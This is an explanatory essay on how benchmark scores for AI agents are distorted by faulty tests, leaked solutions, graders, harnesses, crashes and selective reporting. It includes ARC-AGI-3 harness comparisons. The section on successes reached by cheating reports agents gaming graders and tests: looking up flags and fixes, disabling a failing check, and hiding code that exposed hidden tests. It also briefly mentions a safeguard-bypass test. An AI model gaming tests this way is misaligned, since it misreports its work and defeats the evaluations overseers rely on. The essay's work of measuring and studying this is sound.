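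METR's maintainers also checked for false failures by reviewing 31 patches, across 27 tasks, that the tests had rejected. They would have accepted a rejected patch on only one task. This result is compatible with OpenAI's count, because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR counted cases in which tests had done so. An unfair test affects a model's result only if the model has fixed the bug. One in 27 is also a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 18%.

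If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, close to that limit. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording for some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training.

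Faulty tests and leaked solutions therefore reinforce each other. Remembering the original fix helps a model that couldn't find one itself, and if the test is overly strict, it also gives that model an advantage over an equally skilled one that writes a different correct fix. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

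It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best score had by then reached 80.3%, which requires passing at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. The benchmark's faults can therefore both raise and lower scores, and a reader can't correct for them by adding a fixed number of points.

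### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric can reward an agent's report of its work rather than the work itself. ComtradeBench, a trade-records benchmark by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, originally used a six-criterion rubric that judged correctness by comparing the number of records with the number the agent reported. Invented records with a consistent report scored 0.987, the same as correct records, and an empty file with a tidy report and log scored 0.648. Correct records scored 0.398 lower when the report contradicted them.

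Such errors can produce a false scientific finding. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues had preregistered a stress test with the rubric as its grader, and the rubric scores showed the predicted effect. When they regraded the same runs by comparing the records with the true ones, the effect disappeared. Preregistration kept them from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but it couldn't make the rubric valid.

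Model graders can grade work that has no answer key, and evaluators often judge them by how well they agree with other graders. In one of Gringras's checks, GPT-5.2 regraded 200 responses and agreed with the original labels in 90% of the cases that were kept. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79. The original labels were "safe" 4.5 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2's. Two graders can therefore agree on most responses and still produce overall scores that differ by more than many published leads.

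Two models may also agree because they make the same mistakes, as may have happened with the failure labels in Memphis. People still grade some material better than models do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than humans when METR had them score philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compares how models and people judge the benchmark's tasks, rather than answers to them. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups reviewed separately. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while teams of five engineers per task found 249. The engineers' labels overlapped with the faults the agents named in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem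 in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, so the agents were most likely to overlook the fault that inflates scores. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so both counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

### Task validity and outcome validity

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a guide for people who build tests of agents, separates two requirements for a fair pass, which *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) defines. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, so a shortcut in the environment violates it. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent completed the task, and a careless check of the result violates this requirement.

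Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack copies of web applications with known security flaws. In three of its tasks, the agent has to make the application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server. One of these tasks is supposed to require building a malicious website, but an agent running GPT-4o kept succeeding at it by contacting the server itself. The new version of the server accepts traffic only from the application. Agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

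Nine other tasks involve a time-based SQL injection, in which the attacker inserts a pause command into a database query and infers data from the delays. The old grader searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. Agents now have to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Some of that drop may come from the harder requirement, since an agent that injects a working pause but can't extract the data now fails too.

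Regrading can repair only the second type of fault, where the grader scored the result incorrectly. An evaluator can then apply a better check to the saved runs. If the environment contained a shortcut, the saved runs don't show what the agent would have done without it, so the evaluator has to close the shortcut and run the task again.

### Runs that crash, time out or refuse

Some runs end without work to grade. The evaluator can count them as failures, leave them out or repeat them, and this choice can change the direction of a result. Gringras tested Gemini 3 Pro on multiple-choice safety questions with and without a ReAct harness. Its replies were unreadable 3.4% of the time with the harness and 1.0% without it. The harness lowered the safety score by 1.6 points when unreadable replies were counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out. In Starace's experiment,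 the same choice doubled Opus's gain over its ReAct score.

Leaving runs out biases the score unless they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. Crashes tend to happen in long runs on hard tasks, so leaving them out usually inflates the system's score. Counting them as failures lowers the score for faults that may be the evaluator's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks, which avoids both errors but takes more time. The choice may matter little for timeouts, since most of the runs that timed out in Liu and Han's experiment would apparently have failed anyway.

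Refusals are deliberate, so repeating the run may not change them. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the questions in a biology test and answers 80% of the others correctly. It scores 72% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are excluded. The lower score reflects what a user would get, while the higher one is closer to the model's ability in biology, provided the refused questions are no harder than the rest. That is doubtful if the model refuses the most advanced questions.

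### Successes reached by cheating

In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, searched the records of its own agent evaluations for cheating. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people checked the successful ones. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent finds information it shouldn't have, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic check without solving the task.

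On Cybench, GPT-5 found the secret flag in an online walkthrough three times and o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that contained the fix, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked in the real program. In one case, it disabled the check that had been failing. Five tasks are one percentage point, which is less than the usual noise. The effect can be larger on small benchmarks such as CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which has 15 tasks. There, five models caused the required damage without using the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding, instead of sending a crafted request that would trap it in an endless loop.

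These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed cases. Attempts were far more common than successes. Every model that CAISI checked tried to guess a flag on Cybench at least once, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores those files before grading. But in Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix most of the time, so a low rate for one set of models doesn't mean the rate will be low for another.

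When cheating is common, the score depends mainly on how the evaluator counts it. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before it changes a grade. It normally counts cheating as failure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability in three ways:

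| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the last is too high unless it could have solved all of them. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

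METR also thinks that harness prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats. Cheating may be becoming rarer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### The same questions in two answer formats

Changing the answer format changes both the task and the grader. Gringras gave five models 220 questions from five benchmarks, once as multiple choice and once as open-ended questions. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, and a model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open-ended ones. Three of the benchmarks measure safety: sycophancy, social bias (BBQ) and the repetition of common falsehoods (TruthfulQA). The other two, general knowledge (MMLU) and factual questions about AI, served as controls.

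| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Multiple-choice options change what the model has to do. On a knowledge question, the model can recognise the right answer or rule out the wrong ones, which is easier than recalling the answer. On a sycophancy question, the options show the model the flattering answer, which it would have to think of itself in the open version.

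A lenient model grader could also explain the higher safety scores, but if it were equally lenient everywhere, the control scores should have risen too, and they didn't. The earlier post treated this as strong evidence that the effect was real. It also gave a difference of 16.2 points for BBQ, which the paper has since corrected to 4.8. The paper is rightly more cautious about the controls. Knowledge questions are harder without answer options, so the 9.2-point drop on MMLU could hide some leniency. Part of that drop comes from questions that make no sense without their options. Leaving out three of them reduced the difference from 8.8 points to 6.0 in the runs without a harness. The results on the ten questions about AI are consistent with any difference from −16 to +15 points.

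The grader also had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on one and strict on another. A check of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient grades, but with so few answers the true rate of lenient grading could still be around 10%, twice the score difference. The experiment therefore shows that the two procedures give different scores, but not how much of the difference comes from the model's behaviour and how much from the grading.

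The combined effect matters most when comparing models, and on sycophancy it varied widely between them. GPT-5.2 scored 2.9 points higher in the open format than in multiple choice, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher. GPT-5.2 therefore led Opus by 15 points in multiple choice but trailed it by 15 in the open format. With 70 questions, each lead is only about two standard errors, but a 30-point swing is hard to attribute to chance.

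A harness can change a question's format without the evaluator noticing. One of Gringras's harnesses divides each question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score of six models by 7.3 points. The step that divided the question had dropped the answer options, so most of the copies answered an open-ended question, and only the final step included the options. When Gringras put the options back for five of the models, four recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

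## What leaderboards and published papers show

Whoever enters a model on a public leaderboard chooses the harness, the budget and the date, so a gap between two entries can have several causes at once. However, leaderboards cover far more models and tasks than any experiment could practically test.

### Harness gaps on public leaderboards

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a research group at Princeton University, lists the accuracy and cost of agents on nine benchmarks. For most of these benchmarks, it includes results from a general harness and from at least one harness built for that benchmark.

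Some gaps between harnesses are very large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote three from a 50-task selection of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, and 34% in the general harness. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. With 50 tasks and one run each, the standard error of such a gap is about nine points, so chance can't explain these differences. Sonnet and GPT-5 each lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in both harnesses.

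On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On SWE-Bench Pro, the six leading models in one standard harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of these scores, 45.9%, but scored 55.4% in Claude Code. If its Claude Code score were compared with the other five models' standard-harness scores, Opus would appear to lead by at least 9.5 points, but its lead over them in the same harness is at most 4.9 points.

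The programming interface used to reach a model can affect its score as much as the harness. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use. Plain question tests are less sensitive to setup. According to Epoch AI, developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs.

### Harnesses and price

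Harnesses differ in running cost as well as accuracy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, plotted accuracy against price for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the most extreme cases, a specialist harness reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the price. The authors estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching to the specialist harness in those cases would lower the price by as much as roughly two years of progress.

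They also asked whether the model or the harness explains more of the variation in accuracy. They started with a regression that used only price and benchmark to predict accuracy, then added either the models or the harnesses. Adding the harnesses improved the fit more. However, better models usually cost more, so including price already accounts for part of the difference between models. The result is therefore about accuracy at a given price, and doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model for accuracy overall.

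The baseline also affects these results. Here it is the leaderboard's general harness, in which the model takes every action, even a web search, by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues note that specialist harnesses would look even better against a baseline with no tools. They would presumably look worse against a well-developed general product.

### Why leaderboard gaps often exceed experimental ones

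Many of the gaps in controlled experiments were small, and even the largest in Starace's, 28 points, is well below the leaderboard's 48.

One reason is that the leaderboard compares harnesses built for different purposes. A specialist harness may contain tools and instructions that suit one benchmark and little else, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some may be overfitted. When both harnesses are mature coding tools, the gap looks closer to those measured in experiments. The 9.5 points that Opus gained on SWE-Bench Pro fall within the range of 8.5 to 13 that Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured in their controlled grid.

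Selective submission widens the gaps further. A developer can try several harnesses and publish the best result. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, and between 72% and 75% in a harness from xAI, its developer. A team whose new harness performs badly can choose not to submit it. Other results are missing because runs are expensive, with one pass through GAIA costing as much as $2,829. People who write about harness effects also tend to quote the largest gaps they find, which are the most likely to be partly due to luck or a fault.

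Entries also differ in date and budget. One team may have spent months on its harness and another a few days. Epoch AI found that hosting companies served a newly released model noticeably worse than established ones. Such faults usually disappear over time, so the same model in the same harness could score higher a few months after its release. A leaderboard gap is a fair guide to how far two published scores for one model can differ, but it probably overstates the effect of changing only the harness.

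### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked which conclusions leaderboard data can support. They used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. For example, a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. Researchers can use the theory to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each, and from combinations such as an examiner who favours one pupil's style. On an agent leaderboard, the models correspond to the pupils, the tasks to the questions and the harnesses to the examiners.

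The analyst first decides what to rank. For a ranking of models, the signal is the variance between the models' average performance over all tasks and harnesses of the kind tested. The error is whatever could change the order if someone drew new tasks and harnesses. With T tasks and H harnesses,

reliability = V_M / [V_M + V_MT/T + V_MH/H + V_E/(T × H)]

V_M is the variance between models. V_MT measures how much some tasks suit particular models, V_MH measures how much some harnesses do, and V_E is the remaining variance, including random variation between runs. Reliability ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between measured performance and the long-run averages. The formula leaves out harness effects that raise every model's score by the same amount, because they don't change the models' ranking.

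Suppose that V_M and V_MH are both 1, V_MT is 2 and V_E is 3. These invented numbers give the following reliabilities:

| Harnesses | 50 tasks | 500 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With one harness, increasing the number of tasks from 50 to 500 raises the reliability from 0.48 to 0.50. Using the same 500 runs per model to test 50 tasks in each of ten harnesses would give 0.87. A model that happens to suit the only harness in use has that advantage on every task, so averaging over more tasks never removes it. Finding out that the advantage is specific to that harness requires testing the model in others.

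Someone choosing a complete system gets the same advantage as part of it, so a good match between model and harness counts as signal, as does a harness that is better for every model. The error comes only from the choice of tasks and from single runs. Suppose the variance between harnesses is also 1 and the variance from tasks that suit particular harnesses is 2. The signal variance is then 3, and the error variance with 50 tasks is (2 + 2 + 3)/50, or 0.14. The reliability for ranking systems is therefore 0.96, while the same data rank models with a reliability of 0.48 to 0.87.

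Hardy and colleagues estimated the real variances from 29,923 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They counted each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. Because each run either succeeds or fails, they modelled the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the task, the model, the harness and their combinations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
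|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

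All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but only two rank models with a reliability above 0.75. An unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more could raise its reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The model figures appear to assume one harness per model, since the paper's variance estimates reproduce its projections only under that assumption. If so, adding harnesses would help far more than adding tasks. By the formula, averaging over four harnesses would raise the limit on SWE-bench Verified Mini from 0.55 to 0.83 and on GAIA from 0.33 to 0.66, provided the added harnesses resembled the existing ones.

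These estimates are rough, because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the model rankings from two randomly chosen harnesses would agree, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58, and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.95. Many combinations of model and harness are also missing. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of 13 models ran in both harnesses, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

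On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models ran in both harnesses at the same reasoning effort. At least one of the three large gaps that Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote may therefore compare runs at different reasoning efforts, unless the two datasets cover different runs.

Low reliability can also mean that the models are hard to tell apart. If a leaderboard drops its weak models and keeps a dozen similar strong ones, V_M shrinks and reliability falls, even though the tasks and harnesses are the same. This may explain why CORE-Bench Hard has the best agreement between harnesses in this analysis, while Gundlach and colleagues found a negative rank correlation there between Claude Code and a specialist harness. The Claude Code results they describe are for Claude models, so their correlation probably covers a few closely related models, whereas Hardy's estimate covers 34 models of very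 different strength.

The harness also affected which tasks an agent solved. In the pooled data, there is an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depended more on the harness than on the model. Liu and Han found the reverse in their controlled runs, where changing the model altered twice as many results as changing the harness. But their three coding harnesses were similar, while those on the leaderboard range from web browsers to a program that debugs its own code.

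Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helps when ranking models on agent work in general. A model may happen to suit one benchmark, and adding more tasks from that benchmark can't correct for this. For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. They estimate that running 14 tasks from each of the nine would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71. Running the full set costs more than $47,000.

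As a check, they compared their estimates of the models' general ability with results on four outside benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of leaderboard scores. Their estimates had the higher correlation on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models, and none of the differences is conclusive by itself.

### Do rankings hold when the harness changes?

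*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that changing the harness shifts absolute scores but leaves rank order stable. This seems to contradict Hardy's result. The study uses much of the same data, seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, plus Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 101 agents in 23 harnesses.

Ndzomga tested whether an agent's score on part of a benchmark predicts its score on the whole. To check this across harnesses, Ndzomga set aside all agents with one harness, used the others to choose the tasks and fit a prediction formula, and predicted the full scores of the agents set aside. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.92, and the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. They explained only 65% of the variance in scores, compared with 90% when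 Ndzomga set aside one agent at a time. Averaged over all selection methods, the rank correlation was 0.87.

The chosen tasks can predict how agents rank even when they predict the scores poorly. A new harness may make those tasks easier for every agent, so that all the predicted scores are too high by similar amounts and the ranking changes little. The rankings also agree partly because the chosen tasks count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench, even a random 39 of the 89 tasks gave an average rank correlation of 0.98.

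However, Ndzomga was ranking systems, each a model paired with a harness. In the earlier invented example with unequal gains, Model A led in the plain harness and Model B in the richer one. A shorter test that put these four systems in the right order would pass Ndzomga's check perfectly, but it wouldn't show which model is better, because that depends on the harness.

The two studies therefore mostly agree. Ndzomga's high rank correlations are consistent with Hardy's reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for systems. Hardy and colleagues also found that 15 random tasks per benchmark mostly preserved the models' order by average score, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But that order is based on the harnesses already on the leaderboard, and neither result shows how the models would rank in other harnesses.

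Ndzomga and Hardy differ over how far to trust rankings. Ndzomga argues that a ranking is safer than a score because a distortion that shifts or stretches the whole scale doesn't change the order. This is true if the harness treats all models alike, but not if it favours some of them, which Hardy's estimates suggest is common.

Direct comparisons of rankings give mixed results. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.17 between the general harness and a specialist one, so about 58% of model pairs kept their order. On SciCode, the order was largely the same across harnesses. The GAIA figure is imprecise, because with about 13 models in both harnesses, as in Hardy's data, chance alone would typically move τ by about 0.2. In Starace's controlled experiment on the harder GAIA questions, at least nine of the ten model pairs kept their order between any two harnesses. But those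 five models differed widely in capability, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.5, and a harness is less likely to reverse such large differences.

### Papers that test older models

The models tested in published research may also be out of date by the time anyone reads about them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined this problem in *Frontier Lag*, covering medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a residual group of other fields. They searched a database of scholarly publications for papers from 2022 to early 2026 and had a language model read the titles and abstracts. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task. They could also analyse the full text of 4,766.

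The study measured how far behind each paper was using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. A paper's gap was the difference between the best model available to the public at the time of the test and the best model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

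The size of this gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Most papers don't state when the authors ran the test, and for those the audit assumes 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.8 points if the assumed delay is zero and 3.8 if it is a year. The 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index had a median gap of 3.52 points. Their authors may be more careful, so the gap could be larger in the other papers. But this figure requires no guess about dates, so much of the headline gap may come from the assumption. Papers lag behind the best models in all five fields and with every assumed delay, so that conclusion is secure.

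The gap grew by about four points a year. The audit classed the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026. Only 33 of these named such a model. Most of the others identified the model just as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5. Taking the date into account when classifying "ChatGPT" lowers the overall median gap to 9.0 points.

A study of an older model can be sound, and its authors may have had no access to a newer one. The problem is when conclusions go beyond the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusion about AI or language models in general. A doctor who reads that language models fail at diagnosis may not learn that the paper tested a small model without reasoning or web search. The audit repeated none of the tests, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

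It also doesn't measure how much weak test conditions lowered the scores. To illustrate the possible size of the effect, it starts from a published score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning and removing tools. Multiplying the estimated losses together leaves 9.9%. This is weak evidence about the effect of test conditions, because only three of the nine losses come from measurements on that benchmark, and each of those three also reflects a switch to an older model.

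### What papers disclose

Most papers don't describe their test conditions, so readers can't allow for weak ones. The next table gives the share of full-text papers that reported each setting, excluding papers to which the setting didn't apply.

| Setting | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
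| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Papers rarely described the harness either. The share that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. If a paper doesn't mention tools, the model may not have had any, or the description may have left them out. Gringras and Salahshoor can't distinguish these cases, so their figures show how often readers lack the information, not how often the test conditions were weak.

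Papers in leading journals do better on some items. The audit summarises a study by Ko and colleagues (2025), which checked 159 medical papers from the top tenth of journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version, 50.9% the date and 49.1% the exact prompt. Only 15.1% reported how they handled randomness in the model's answers, and 6.3% reported whether the model could search the web.

There is less evidence about the other parts of an evaluation. The eight settings that Gringras and Salahshoor recorded do not include hint levels, environment seeds or graders. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough indicator of developers' reporting. It scores how much companies publish about their models, and its average fell from 58 to 40 between its two latest releases. But the index covers much more than evaluation, so the fall doesn't show that developers now publish less about harnesses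 in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

Most benchmarks publish only total scores, and outsiders can't estimate from totals alone how much of a ranking depends on the harness. Ndzomga could do the study only because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Terminal-Bench publish each agent's results on each task.

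## Choosing fair conditions and reporting the result

Evaluators disagree about which harness makes a comparison fair. Some favor running every model in one common harness. Others favor giving each model the harness that suits it best, testing products exactly as customers get them, or using several harnesses and reporting how much the results differ. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test case because ARC Prize now publishes scores for it from two harnesses.

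### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, infer the goal and plan its moves. The games don't rely on language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize collected the baseline data from about 500 members of the public.

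The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction when the record gets long. ARC Prize doesn't give models a code interpreter or web search by default.

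OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It did so with a provider adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize has published a fuller set of results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra:

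| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

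The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts 62.7% with 99.9%, but those scores were measured at different reasoning efforts. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 80 points at the low one. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only three in the Provider Adapter, where every score was close to the ceiling. Oddly, the model did worse with low effort than with none, but this could be chance because ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting.

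The Standard score is evidence of how well a model plays when it must manage its own notes in an interface that no developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is evidence of what the model can do with its developer's memory features, which is closer to how customers use it. ARC Prize doesn't take either score as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and a narrow format, unlike most of what people do.

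Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. ARC Prize lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent rise of 92 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but Sol's score came from OpenAI's own harness and the public games. The Opus score came from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses a different, semi-private set of games. Sol scored 7.8% on that leaderboard.

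The choice of harness can also change which model is ahead. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard harness, nearly nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-6.2 is ahead, with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. Fable's listed score is so far above its Standard one that it presumably comes from an adapter too.

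### The same harness for every model

If two models run in the same harness, a difference between their scores can't come from one team having built a better harness. ARC Prize's original reason for using a single harness was to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build a system around it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

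Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that evaluators who customise the harness for each model may be tempted to tune it until the score goes up. It considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models.

The main objection to a common harness is that it can still favour some models. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol was at a disadvantage when the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted that reasoning after every move. A model that writes thorough notes would lose less from the deletion, even if it were no better at the games.

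ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and that the Standard harness provides all the information a model needs. This is a reasonable standard for AGI, but it is a weaker defence of using the harness to compare today's models with one another or with people, because a human player doesn't forget the reasoning behind the last move. The Duke result shows that strategies written for one game don't carry over to another. It doesn't settle whether these comparisons are fair, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no strategy for any game.

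In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, its own coding agent, as an example of a fixed harness for comparing systems. Codex is open source, but OpenAI develops it together with its models, so rivals could fairly object to using it as the common harness. A third-party harness avoids that conflict of interest, but it may still suit some models better than others.

### The best harness for each model

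In its guidance, OpenAI distinguishes controlled comparisons from claims about capability. For capability claims, it treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure, because a model that could do a task in a better setup has the capability whether or not the evaluator found that setup. This argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can choose the harness, so a test in a plain one can be falsely reassuring. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a harness that applied a single bypass method to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A test with simpler prompts would have supported only a narrower claim about the safeguards.

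If each model has its own harness, however, the scores also depend on how much work went into each harness, so a developer with a large engineering team can make a weaker model look stronger. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue". He accepts this as long as evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

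Disclosure helps readers interpret such a comparison but doesn't make the effort equal. OpenAI's guidance asks evaluators to label the result as a comparison of systems, which is more accurate. An evaluator could go further by giving each model the same number of hours of tuning on tasks that don't count towards the score. The Provider Adapter is a compromise between the two approaches, because each developer supplies its own memory features but nobody supplies a plan for the games.

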